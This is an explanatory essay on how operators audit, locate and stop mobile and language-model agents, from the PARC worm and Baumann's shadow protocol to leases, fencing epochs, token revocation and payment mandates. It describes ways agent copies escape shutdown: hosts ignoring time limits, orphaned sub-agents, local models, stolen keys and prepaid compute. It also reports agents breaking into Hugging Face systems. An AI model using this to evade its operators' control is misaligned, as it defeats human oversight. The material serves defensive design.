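Vigna's and Hohl's methods work because an ordinary program gives the same result whenever it receives the same inputs. Hohl required hosts to record any random numbers the agent used. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two honest runs can differ. Even with the randomness switched off, small rounding differences between machines can change a word, which may change everything after it.

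Suppose a model pays a certain invoice 90 per cent of the time and queries it 10 per cent of the time. Two honest runs will then disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a strict comparison would wrongly flag an honest host in nearly one case in five. A dishonest host that wanted the invoice queried could claim that this was one of the 10 per cent. Queries on eight out of ten similar invoices would be suspicious, since the odds against that are more than two million to one, but a single decision about a large payment would be very weak evidence. Voting has the same problem, because three honest hosts asked to write an email will probably produce three different emails, with no majority.

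The usual solution is to treat the model's reply as an input and record it. An inspector can then rerun the program around the model with the recorded reply and check whether it carried out the actions specified in the reply. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a University of Southampton thesis, developed a form of tracing that suits this because it records only the agent's inputs and outputs. But the host makes the recording and could invent the reply. The consultant would need the model provider to sign its replies or keep its own log of them. If the provider's record also covered the prompts, she could check whether the host had changed them.

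### Why the agent acted

Suppose that the consultant has a complete and accurate record, and it shows that the assistant paid $4,000 into the wrong account. The prompt contained the false note about the bank details, an invoice with the same account number, and an old instruction to pay this client promptly. The log shows all three, but not which of them led the model to make the payment. She cannot read the model's reasoning if the provider encrypts it, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

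*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, lists what an inspector would want to know about each memory, including its source, when it was valid, whether it conflicted with other memories, why the agent retrieved it and what it influenced. The survey notes that recording all this conflicts with how agents use memory, because they work best with short notes that they keep condensing. Each time an agent condenses its notes, it may lose details an inspector later needs.

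The consultant could test a copy of the assistant that has no access to her real accounts, giving it the same invoice 20 times with the note and 20 times without. If the copy pays the wrong account 18 times with the note and twice without, the note strongly affects this model. That is a good reason to remove the note, even though she can't be certain that it caused the original payment.

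## Finding and stopping an agent that has moved

An operator who finds something badly wrong in an agent's records will usually want to stop the agent, but has to reach it first. Researchers ran into this problem before mobile agents existed. Around 1980, John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote "worms", programs that spread across idle computers in their building, and lost control of one overnight.

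### The worm at Xerox PARC

The building had more than 100 computers on a local network, and at night many of them ran only a memory test. A worm consisted of several segments, each on a different machine. As Shoch and Hupp explained in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), a segment that needed another machine queried computers one by one until one replied that it was idle, then had that computer restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments sent each other regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and recruited a replacement.

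Researchers left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of machines crashed the next morning. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. The researchers suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that it could load onto a new machine but not run there. The worm therefore stayed below its full size and kept looking for more machines. Nobody could tell which computers still held working segments, and some of the computers were in locked rooms.

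Shoch and Hupp had given every worm an emergency stop that a special network packet would trigger. They sent the packet from a separate control program, and all worm activity stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

Shoch and Hupp could stop their worm without finding it, by broadcasting a packet that every segment contained code to obey. The packet could reach every machine because they were all on Xerox's network. An operator whose agent might be on any rented server in the world can't broadcast to all of those servers. Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set limit, but it also had to be able to monitor the whole network.

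They also described how a network fault could turn one worm into two. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the repeater between them. Each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement, so there are two complete worms when the repeater is reconnected. Similar duplication can occur in Wactorz when it restarts an agent at its old host because the new host has not confirmed the move.

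### Agents that nobody needs any more

In the 1990s Joachim Baumann, at the University of Stuttgart, worked out ways to stop mobile agents across a network. *A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* (Baumann, 1997) distinguishes active termination, finding an agent and ending it, from passive termination, in which the operator withdraws the agent's permission to run and the system removes it later. Passive termination doesn't require knowing where the agent is, but the system needs a rule for deciding which agents may continue.

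An agent that no longer has anyone or anything entitled to keep it running is an orphan. Orphans are easy to recognise in ordinary client-server software, because a server works for a particular client, and the work becomes pointless if that client disappears. Baumann gave an example in which this test fails. An agent creates a second agent, tells it to report to a third agent that doesn't exist yet, and then ends. The second agent has lost its creator, but somebody will still want its results. No host could work this out by watching the second agent, so the system's designers have to specify what each agent depends on.

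Language-model agents can also leave orphans. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that delegates tasks to sub-agents it has launched. When someone terminates the supervisor, the sub-agents keep running without anyone seeing or governing them. The paper recommends passing the interruption down from the supervisor to its sub-agents. This requires a list of the sub-agents that outlives the supervisor, and they may have moved since the supervisor launched them.

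Baumann compared three ways of keeping track of agents or limiting their lives, which he called energy, path and shadow.

### Energy

An agent starts with a fixed amount of energy, a number that its host keeps. The host deducts energy for each service the agent uses and a little more for every interval it stays alive. It deducts less from a sleeping agent than from an active one. When the energy falls below a threshold, the host alerts the agent, which can send a message home requesting more and sleep while it waits. The application that sent out the agent decides whether to grant the request. If the energy reaches zero, the host removes the agent.

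Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy left and uses one unit a minute when awake and a tenth of a unit a minute when asleep. It can work for another 10 minutes or sleep for 100 minutes while it waits for an answer to its request for more energy, so a short network fault will not kill it. The operator can only refuse the next request and wait for the agent to run out, and cannot say when that will happen because the agent can sleep to make its energy last longer.

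When an agent creates another agent, the child's energy comes from the parent's supply. If the child received a fresh supply, a malicious agent could create a sleeping child that woke up when its parent died and created a child of its own, so the family would never run out of energy. For the same reason, the system needs a limit on how much energy one agent can hold.

A host can tell whether an agent has run out of energy without contacting anyone. A dishonest host also gains nothing by stealing energy, because it cannot spend it as it could money. However, the application has to be available when its agents run low. Baumann mentioned an application that starts only every other week to collect what its agents have found. Its agents would need two weeks' worth of energy, which is so much that the limit would hardly restrain them.

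### Path

With the path method, each host that an agent leaves keeps a record of where the agent went next. Baumann called this record a proxy. To find the agent, the operator starts at the home host and follows the records to the agent's current host. The operator can then end the agent.

This creates no extra traffic until someone looks for the agent, and the agent never has to contact its home host. Once a search finds the agent, the home host can store its new location and the hosts in between can delete their records. If the agent returns to a host it has already visited, the system can remove the loop.

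The operator can follow the path only if every host on it is reachable. If each is reachable 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 20-host path works about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 50-host path about 61 per cent. If one host shuts down for good, the operator cannot follow the path past it. An agent that nobody can find also has no time limit, so it may run indefinitely.

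### Shadow

The shadow method combines a time limit with a path. A shadow is a small record that the operator's application places on a host with a permanent network connection. Every agent the application sends out depends on that record. Baumann and Rothermel (1998), in *The Shadow Approach*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The agent receives a time to live, the period it may run before its permission must be renewed. Its current host counts this down.
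2. When the time reaches zero, the agent's host sends a message to the shadow's host, giving the agent's identifier and location. The agent cannot move while its host waits for a reply.
3. If the shadow still exists, its host records the agent's location and can grant a new time to live.
4. If the shadow no longer exists, the agent is an orphan and its host removes it.
5. If the shadow's host does not answer, the agent's host tries several more times. If it still gets no answer, it presumes that the shadow is gone and removes the agent.

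The consultant could use this method to control a group of research agents on rented servers. She would put the shadow on a server that stays online, since her laptop is often closed. She could then stop the whole group by deleting the shadow, without knowing where any of the agents were.

If she couldn't wait for the permissions to expire, she could try to find the agents by following their paths. These are shorter than in the path method because the shadow's host receives each agent's location at every renewal, and the hosts can then delete the older records. If an agent moves every 15 minutes and renews every hour, she never has to follow more than about four moves. If each host is available 99 per cent of the time, a four-host path works about 96 per cent of the time. A broken path delays her by at most one renewal period, provided the agent's host can still reach the shadow's host.

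In this method, Baumann required the host to check the agent's permission. A faulty agent might forget to check and a malicious one might refuse, but an honest host can end either. The agent also cannot switch to a different shadow. Each shadow can specify how long the host should wait for an answer, but the host applies its own maximum, since an operator could otherwise set a wait of several years to avoid the check.

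A child agent gets the same shadow as its parent and only the parent's remaining time. Suppose an agent starts at 9:00 with 60 minutes and creates a child at 9:59. If the child received a fresh 60 minutes, it could run until 10:59 without anyone checking the shadow, and it could create another child at 10:58. The agent's descendants could then keep running indefinitely, even if the shadow had been deleted at 9:30. Under Baumann's rule, the child created at 9:59 has one minute left, and its host has to contact the shadow's host at 10:00.

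Agents that share a shadow can also share renewals. If two of them meet on one host, the one with less time left receives the other's remaining time, which saves a message. The operator may then lose the path to an individual agent, because the hosts still delete their records on the old schedule. Baumann and Rothermel showed that a stop order sent along all the known paths still reaches the whole group. The consultant could therefore end all her research agents quickly, but she might not be able to do the same for one particular agent.

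| | Energy | Path | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of termination | Passive | Active | Both |
| What limits the agent's life | Its energy supply | Nothing | Its time to live |
| Longest wait for a passive stop | No fixed limit | Not available | Time to live plus contact attempts |
| Extra messages while agents run | Requests for energy | None | One check per agent per renewal |
| Main weakness | The application must be available to send energy | One unreachable host breaks the path | A long outage of the shadow's host kills healthy agents |

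### How long a stop takes

Baumann and Rothermel calculated that a passive stop takes at most the time to live plus the time allowed for contacting the shadow's host. With a time to live of 60 minutes and three contact attempts of 5 minutes each, the limit is 75 minutes.

Suppose one agent renews its permission at 9:00 and the consultant deletes the shadow a moment later. The agent can keep working until 10:00, when its host tries to renew. If the shadow's host replies that the shadow is gone, the agent ends then. If the shadow's host has crashed, the agent's host makes its three attempts and ends the agent at 10:15. Every other agent that depends on the shadow renewed earlier, so it ends sooner.

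The limit is only as accurate as the clocks on the hosts. A clock that loses a minute every hour would stretch 75 minutes to a little over 76. A slow reply could also add time, unless the agent's host counts each new hour from when it asked for permission rather than when the answer arrived.

The same rule terminates healthy agents if the shadow's host is down for more than 15 minutes. Suppose 1,000 agents depend on one shadow and their renewals are spread evenly over the hour. In a 30-minute outage, about 250 agents will be terminated, because their renewals fall due in the first 15 minutes and all their attempts fail. If the outage lasts 75 minutes, none will be left. An operator might accept this for agents that search for flights, but it could do serious harm if an agent had to keep working through a long disconnection.

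Allowing more contact attempts protects healthy agents but delays stops whenever the shadow's host is unreachable. Shorter permissions make stops faster but need more messages. Cutting the permission length from 60 minutes to one minute raises the number of checks for 1,000 agents from 1,000 to 60,000 an hour, and each check takes a request and a reply.

Shortening the permission to one minute doesn't guarantee a fast stop, because with three 5-minute attempts the limit is still 16 minutes. Cutting each attempt to 10 seconds would lower the limit to 90 seconds, but then an outage of just over 30 seconds would start to kill healthy agents, and a server restart can easily take longer than that.

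Baumann and Rothermel also allowed the shadow to move, so that it could stay near a group of agents travelling together and reduce long-distance traffic. The shadow leaves a chain of forwarding records behind, and a break in that chain can prevent renewals. One variant tolerates longer breaks, but a passive stop can then take up to twice the time to live, or two hours in the example.

*Control algorithms for mobile agents* (1999), a Stuttgart thesis comparing the three methods, rates the shadow method's fault tolerance as excellent. Baumann and Rothermel were more cautious, writing that the method withstands short faults but "does not cope well with lasting faults". They planned to investigate replicating the shadow. Replicas would make outages rarer, but the operator would have to make sure that a deletion reached every replica, because any that missed it could keep renewing permissions.

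Baumann suggested instead giving the agent a limited amount of energy when the shadow's host is unreachable. The agent could then either continue working or sleep until the connection returned. This would save some healthy agents, but a sleeping agent could again outlast any fixed deadline.

### Unreachable hosts and leases

Baumann and Rothermel point out that a crash and a network split look the same from any other machine. Waiting longer doesn't show which has happened, because the internet sets no limit on how long a message can be delayed.

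If permissions expire, there is no need to guess whether a holder that doesn't answer is still active. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. If a workstation has a 10-second lease on its copy of a word-processing program, the server must not change the program during those 10 seconds without the workstation's approval. To install a new version, the server requests approval from every workstation that holds a lease. If one doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease expires.

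The server never determines whether the silent workstation has crashed, and it doesn't need to. If the workstation is still running, it will detect that its lease has expired and check with the server before using the old copy again.

A time to live works the same way for permission to run. Suppose the consultant's server stops answering after a move, and she wants to restart the assistant on her laptop. Enoch would leave the laptop fenced until she confirmed that nothing was active on the server, which she can't do while it isn't answering. If the assistant on the server had a 60-minute permission under the shadow method, she could delete its shadow, wait 75 minutes plus a margin for clock error, and start the assistant on the laptop. The old instance would have ended by then, whether the server had crashed or only lost its connection.

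Only some clock errors are dangerous. In Gray and Cheriton's system, mistakes happen if the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, because the server may then change a file while the workstation still treats its copy as valid. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. For the consultant, the dangerous cases are a fast clock on her side and a slow one on the server.

Gray and Cheriton build in a margin by shortening the lease at the workstation:

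t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease's length according to the server, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time a computer needs to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for clock differences. If a 60-minute lease takes two seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by up to a minute, the host should let the agent run for just under 59 minutes.

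A host crash can let an agent run long after its operator thought it had ended. Suppose the host saves a checkpoint of an agent with 20 minutes left to run, crashes, and comes back a week later. If the checkpoint records only "20 minutes remaining", the agent can run for another 20 minutes. Recording an expiry time, such as 10:00 on 3 March, prevents this if the host's clock shows the right date.

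The operator's side can crash too. Gray and Cheriton's server can recover safely without a complete list of leases, as long as it keeps a record of the longest lease it has granted and waits that long before changing any file. A service that issues permissions to agents could do the same. Even if it lost all its records, every agent would have ended or be due for renewal after one full period.

In calculations for one system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep files consistent to about a tenth of the traffic needed when workstations checked every time they used a file. Longer leases saved little more. These figures don't transfer directly to agents, because an agent may lose unfinished work when its permission expires, while a workstation just asks for a new lease.

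One of their refinements could reduce the number of renewal messages. For widely used files, the server regularly broadcasts a lease extension to all workstations. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire. An operator with 1,000 agents on one local network could broadcast a single renewal every minute instead of answering 60,000 checks an hour, and could stop the agents by ending the broadcasts.

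### Stop commands in the FIPA and MASIF standards

Around 2000, two standards gave hosts a common set of commands for controlling agents. One, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2000), required every platform (the machines and software that run a group of agents) to have exactly one agent management system. This program keeps a list of the platform's agents and controls their life cycle.

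In FIPA's model, an agent may ignore a "quit" request to shut itself down, but it cannot refuse "destroy", with which the management system ends it by force. Either the agent or the management system can suspend the agent, but only the management system can resume it. Only the agent can start a move, but once it arrives, only the management system can set it running again. The receiving platform could therefore hold a suspicious agent for inspection before letting it run.

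While an agent is suspended or travelling, the platform can store its messages and deliver them when it becomes active. A stop request sent as an ordinary message may therefore not reach the agent until it has resumed. An operator can avoid this delay by sending the order to the management system instead.

The management system has authority over all the machines on its own platform, but only those. If the consultant's agent moves from one company's platform to another's, the first company can no longer destroy it. The consultant has to find out where it went and persuade the second company to act.

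The other standard, MASIF, came from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, and was written specifically for mobile agents. Its commands, listed in *MAFAgentSystem Interface*, let a caller suspend, resume or terminate an agent by name. The caller sends them to the software that runs the agent, not to the agent itself. The terminate command can fail with the error "AgentNotFound" or "TerminateFailed".

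"AgentNotFound" means only that the host queried doesn't have the agent, which may be running on another host. An operator could easily misread it as confirmation that the agent has stopped. Querying every host in turn wouldn't confirm that either, because the agent could move between hosts during the search, and every host could correctly return "AgentNotFound" while the agent was still active.

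OMG's *Mobile Agent V1.0* (2000) describes several ways to track an agent so that such commands reach the right host. The agent or its hosts can update a central directory after every move, or a proxy that stays on the home host can forward messages to the agent's latest location. OMG noted that nobody can reach the agent through its proxy while the home host is offline, which is a problem for people who, like the consultant, may want to send an agent from a laptop and then disconnect the laptop.

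FIPA and MASIF specified commands for stopping an agent, but these are forms of active termination, so someone has to find the agent's current host and get a message to it. A time to live would still work if either step failed.

### Expiring permissions in 2026

Stop commands in current agent protocols also may not stop everything. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examine MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents send each other tasks. In both protocols, cancelling a task asks the other side to stop but does not prove that the work has stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout.

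Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent's work can continue after the agent appears to have stopped. The agent places a message in another company's queue and makes a reservation there. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote program can use it to turn the reservation into a purchase.

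Their own method requires evidence from every registered service before it reports that the agent's authority has no remaining effect. The result can be "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't respond, the result is indeterminate however long the operator waits, because an ordinary timeout only shows that no answer has arrived. Gray and Cheriton can draw a conclusion from the passage of time because they use leases, which are agreements made in advance about what will happen at a certain time.

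*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies leases to an agent's permissions. The agent always has a basic set and can request extra permissions for a limited time. A lease can last at most L/w, where L is 60 minutes and w is a weight for the type of permission. Permission to read can last 60 minutes and permission to write 20, which corresponds to weights of 1 and 3. Holding extra permissions also uses up a budget, and when it runs out, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions.

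The agent doesn't have to cooperate, because the issuer stops honouring a permission when its lease expires. Any password or token that comes with the permission must expire by then too. This is a narrower power than Baumann's, because an agent that has lost all its extra permissions still runs and keeps its basic ones. To end the agent itself, its host would have to lease it permission to run and end the process when that lease expired.

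Baumann's rule about child agents has also returned. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission a finite time to live, and when one agent delegates a permission to another, the second agent's limit τ must satisfy

τ_(i+1) ≤ τ_i

where τ_i is the limit of the agent that delegates. A child can therefore lose a permission before its parent does, but not after. The system removes an expired permission altogether and does not merely mark it as expired.

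This prevents agents from creating descendants indefinitely only if τ is the time remaining or a fixed expiry time. If τ were the original length of the permission, a parent in the last minute of a one-hour permission could still give its child a full hour, and the child could do the same.

### Hosts that ignore the limit

Baumann and Rothermel describe their method as robust against malicious or faulty agents, which is a fair claim if the hosts are honest. Telescript's permits and FIPA's "destroy" command also depend on the host's honesty. An agent cannot refuse the "destroy" command, but the company running the platform can ignore it.

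The 75-minute guarantee therefore covers only agents on hosts that enforce the time limit. For a copy anywhere else, the operator has to rely on outside services that can refuse to deal with it. Suppose the consultant has ten research agents and one is on a dishonest host. When she deletes the shadow, nine agents end within 75 minutes. The tenth keeps running but may also stop contacting the shadow's host, in which case she can't tell from her records which agent is still running.

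## Stopping copies by cutting off what they need

The consultant's tenth research agent is on the host that ignores time limits, so it can run for as long as that host allows. She can't end it, but she may be able to make it useless by cutting off its access to models, accounts and money, because an agent can do very little without them. The same measures work against copies she doesn't know about.

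### Why a stopped agent can come back

Ending a process stops one run of an agent, but anything that holds the agent's state can start another. The consultant's server may have a checkpoint from this morning, the rental company may back up the whole disk every night, and a replica may already be running on a second machine.

Some software restarts agents automatically. In Wactorz, a supervisor program restarts any agent that crashes and reloads its saved state. If the agent keeps crashing, the supervisor keeps trying but waits longer before each attempt, eventually up to an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues chose this because most outages end, and if the supervisor stopped trying, the agent would stay down until somebody noticed. Wactorz also keeps a list of the agents it has created and restarts them all after a reboot. Rebooting the machine therefore doesn't get rid of an agent, and one that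 has been silent for 40 minutes may only be waiting for its next restart. To stop the agent permanently, the operator also has to remove it from the list.

No outsider can prove that every copy of a file is gone. The rental company can prove that it has a file by sending it to the consultant, but to prove that no copy exists, it would have to show her every disk it owns and any other disk the file might have been copied to. Even an honest company that reports deleting the agent may have forgotten about a backup.

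If the consultant encrypted the agent's files from the start, she could destroy the key and leave the copies where they are. She would then have to account for every copy of the key. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), draft guidance for US government agencies and their cloud suppliers, requires the same for retired signing keys, including copies in backups and archives. Keeping track of a key is easier than tracking down an agent's files, since a key is short and can stay inside one piece of hardware. Destroying the key would not affect an instance that is already running.

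A copy on a disk does no harm until someone starts it. Suppose the server's disk fails in six months and the company restores an old backup. The old assistant starts up with its old memory and logins. If the consultant has revoked those logins by then, the assistant can read its notes but can't contact her clients, even if she never found the backup.

Agents can already get onto other people's machines without human help. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to Axios. But a lasting copy would also need a model and a supply of computing power.

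### Fencing at the service

A service can refuse requests from an instance that the operator has replaced. Suppose the consultant's assistant is running on the server with fencing epoch 7 when the server stops answering. She starts a new instance on her laptop with epoch 8 and informs her payment service of the new number. The new instance pays a $400 invoice. An hour later the server reconnects, and the old instance tries to pay the same invoice:

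1. The old instance sends a payment request with the number 7.
2. The payment service looks up the current number for this agent, which is 8.
3. Since 7 is lower than 8, the service refuses the payment.
4. When the new instance sends its next request, with the number 8, the service accepts it.

Her email provider doesn't check epoch numbers. Both instances have a valid login, so the provider sends messages for both, and a client may receive two different answers to one question.

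The payment service must receive the new epoch number, 8, before the old instance's request arrives. If it got the number only from incoming requests, the old instance could make a payment before the new one sent its first request. The service also needs to check that the number is genuine, since a malicious instance could write 8 or 9 in its request. The consultant could sign each number with a key that she keeps away from the agent.

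Fencing separates old instances from new ones, but it can't separate the current instance from a copy of it. If a thief copies the files on the laptop, the copy also has the number 8 and the signature. The consultant would have to move to epoch 9 and make sure only the instance she wants to keep receives the new number.

Zhu and Wang tested the effect of a fence in a simulation without real outside services. In each run, the operator stopped an agent that had already scheduled an action. The action still went through in the two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in the one where the operator withdrew the agent's authority but put no fence at the service. With a fence, the service refused the action in all four runs, including one after a restart and one in which an outdated process tried to act. The runs show that withdrawing authority centrally is not enough if the service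 carrying out the action doesn't check that authority. With only seven scripted runs, the test doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Only the services it uses can stop a detached copy, and they first need a way to recognise it.

### Agent identifiers

Many agents have no identity of their own. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing security threat to agents today. Members of the foundation, which sets standards for online identity, reported that assistants at some private equity firms log in as partners, and that agents at some insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

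If the consultant gave her assistant her own email password, she can shut the assistant out only by changing the password, which also signs out her phone. Until she does, the provider's records won't distinguish her messages from a copy's. The foundation wants every agent to have its own credentials, linked to the person it acts for, so that an organisation can revoke the agent's identity immediately without affecting the person's account or other agents.

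Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving each instance of an agent an identifier. A service could use it to act against only the instance causing trouble. Investigators could use it to connect an agent's activity on several services, or to trace sub-agents back to the agent that created them. Ordinary access tokens can't do this because each belongs to a single service. The proposal depends on services recognising the identifiers, and attackers can steal an identifier like any other credential.

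If the identifier is just a line in the agent's files, every copy has it. Revoking it then blocks every copy, including the one the operator wants to keep, but only at services that check the identifier. If the software gives each copy a new identifier, as elizaOS does on import, revoking the old one blocks none of the copies.

An identifier is more useful for stopping copies if it depends on a key that nobody can copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes credentials that stay in a machine's hardware. A service issues short-lived access tokens that work only with the agent's key, so a thief who copied the agent's files to another machine could not use the tokens there. When the identity provider (the service that vouches for the agent) revokes the agent, the revocation message also destroys the keys. This protects well against ordinary theft, but less well against a host that can extract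 keys from its own hardware, as researchers did with several server chips in 2025.

Services could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a harmful message were spreading from agent to agent, a service could close that channel and leave its website open to people. This works only if agents use the channel. In early 2025, agents had trouble with websites designed for people, but Chan and colleagues warned that this might soon change. That October, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, described it as nearly impossible to tell an agent operating a browser from its user. The paper describes Web Bot Auth, a proposal for agents to attach a cryptographic proof of identity to their web requests. A detached copy could leave the proof out, so the scheme would stop it only at websites that restrict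 visitors without one. Such restrictions could also affect people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Standards work has so far concentrated on easier cases. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a NIST project on identifying agents and ask how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. The project's first phase covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. To most services, a detached copy on a stranger's server would be one of those external agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

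### Access to a hosted model

An agent that uses a hosted model needs the provider to answer its requests. According to the OpenID Foundation, most providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access in March 2026. An API key is a password for programs, and it works for whoever has it.

The consultant can delete the key through her account, and the provider can close the account. A key like this usually has no expiry date, so a copy can keep using it until one of them acts. After that, the copy's next request should fail. Any other program that uses the key will stop too, so if all ten of her research agents share one key, she can't cut off only the tenth.

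A separate key for each agent would solve that problem. The consultant could also keep the key on a gateway, an intermediate server that forwards the agents' requests to the provider. A thief who copied an agent's directory would then get no provider key, and she could block one agent at the gateway without affecting the rest. Some organisations run gateways just to keep keys away from agents.

Cutting off a copy's access to its model fails if the copy can get another one. Zhao and Zhao's agent switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, and a copy with a stolen key could do the same. If the copy runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machine, no provider can refuse its requests. Wactorz, for example, can send every model request to a local model and work without a network connection.

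Some agents hardly need a model once they are running. On Wactorz's smaller machines, agents make no model calls because a model has already written their programs. A people counter on a Raspberry Pi would keep counting even if every model provider cut off the consultant's account.

### Logins and tokens

When a user lets an agent into an account, the service usually gives the agent an access token, which the agent presents with each request. How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks the token. NIST's draft distinguishes two designs. In a stateful system, the service looks up each session in a central record, so a revocation can take effect at the next request. In a stateless system, the token contains a signature and an expiry time, which the service checks without contacting the issuer. This design suits large systems and works across organisations, but the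 service may not learn that someone has revoked the token.

For stateless systems, the draft recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. Its members had seen tokens with four-month lifetimes in use.

Suppose a copy of the consultant's assistant makes 1,000 requests an hour, and she revokes its token just after the service has issued it.

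| Type of token | Longest wait | Requests the copy can still make |
|---|---|---|
| Four months, service doesn't ask the issuer | About 120 days | About 2.9 million |
| One hour, service doesn't ask the issuer | 60 minutes | 1,000 |
| Five minutes, service doesn't ask the issuer | 5 minutes | About 83 |
| Any length, service asks the issuer every time | Until the next request | None |

These figures assume that the copy can't get a new token. Many services also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A copy with a working refresh token can continue indefinitely, even if each access token expires quickly, so the consultant has to revoke both.

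*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens that agents must keep renewing, so a revoked agent fails at its next renewal. Each renewal adds a delay, and the issuer has to be available whenever an agent needs a new token.

South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, as well as how long it lasts, because an agent can do a great deal in a few minutes. A token good for 20 payments would limit the copy to 20 even if the revocation never arrived. But services that accept the same token have to share a count. If five of them counted separately, the copy could make 100 payments.

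Delegated tokens are harder to revoke. Some formats let an agent make a more restricted version of its token and pass it to a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. For example, the assistant, which can read and send email, might give a research agent a token that only allows reading. The consultant's email provider doesn't find out about this second token until someone uses it. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens purely offline.

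One remedy is to notify services faster. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider send them security alerts almost immediately, and a related protocol carries commands to end a particular account's session. Both require the service to take part. A service that receives no alerts will accept the token until it expires.

Revoking too much is also a risk. Zhu and Wang consider an agent that works under the authority of two parties. If the consultant and a business partner share a research agent and she withdraws her permission, deleting the agent would interrupt the partner's work, but leaving it alone might let it keep using her accounts. Zhu and Wang's method lets the agent continue only the work that the partner's permission alone covers, and records the change.

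If an agent loses its credentials but keeps its registration, an administrator or an automatic process could issue it new ones. South therefore recommends permanently removing a compromised agent's identity from every connected system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes giving each agent one of four statuses (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that revoking an agent doesn't erase the record of what it did. Investigators will need that record after an incident, so retiring the agent seems better than removing it, provided that every system refuses to issue credentials to retired agents.

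The consultant will have less to revoke if her agents never hold reusable credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a custodian program keeps the credentials, checks whether the agent has permission, and carries out the operation itself. A copy of the agent's files would then contain no login, unless a key had ended up in the agent's notes. NIST warns in *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, that people often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files, text files and logs.

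She should cut off the copies' access to her email first, because many services let anyone who can read a person's email reset that person's password. Otherwise, a copy could restore logins as she revokes them.

Revocation also fails against credentials she doesn't know about. To make it easy to connect agents to new tools, some servers have let any program register and receive credentials that aren't linked to a person or company. South calls this a critical security flaw. A copy whose registration was revoked could register again under a new name.

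### Money

The consultant or her bank can block the card her assistant uses. A block affects payments that still need approval but doesn't bring back money already spent. It may also cut off things she wants to keep, such as her own subscriptions or the server that holds the records of what went wrong. If the assistant had a separate card with a low limit, she could block that card without these side effects, and the limit would cap her losses until she did.

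New payment systems for agents let a user limit an agent's permission to spend. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an "Intent Mandate" with her instructions, such as to book a flight to Rome for under $300. When the agent finds a flight, the user approves the purchase by signing a "Cart Mandate". If she has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, as long as the purchase meets her conditions exactly.

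A copy that held the same Intent Mandate could also buy a flight to Rome for under $300. The mandate's conditions would stop it from buying anything else, but the user might end up with two tickets unless the merchant or the payment company checked whether an agent had already used the mandate. An expiry date would limit how long the copy could try.

KYAPay, another protocol South describes, combines verified identity details and payment information in one token, so an agent can sign up with an unfamiliar service and pay in a single step. A copy with such a token could open accounts the consultant doesn't know about. If every service checked the token with its issuer, she could stop further sign-ups by revoking it, but she would still have to deal with the accounts the copy had already opened.

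A copy whose money is cut off can still use anything it has already paid for. If it has paid a month's server rent in advance, it can run until the month ends. It may also use free services, or money it has earned or stolen.

### Computing power

Whoever controls a machine can switch it off at once, but the consultant first has to find out which company owns it and persuade that company to act. This may take far longer than the shutdown itself. The company may reasonably hesitate to switch off a customer's server just because a stranger says it is running a copy of her assistant.

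Switching off the machine stops everything else running on it and may destroy evidence in memory, and the copy can still return when the machine restarts.

Cloud companies could refuse in advance to run certain agents. Chan and colleagues discuss auditing cloud companies to check that they run only agents that have passed safety standards, but point out that audits would be ineffective if many people modified agents and ran them themselves. An agent that uses a hosted model needs very little hardware. Any computer that can run a recent version of Python, including a Raspberry Pi, can host Wactorz agents.

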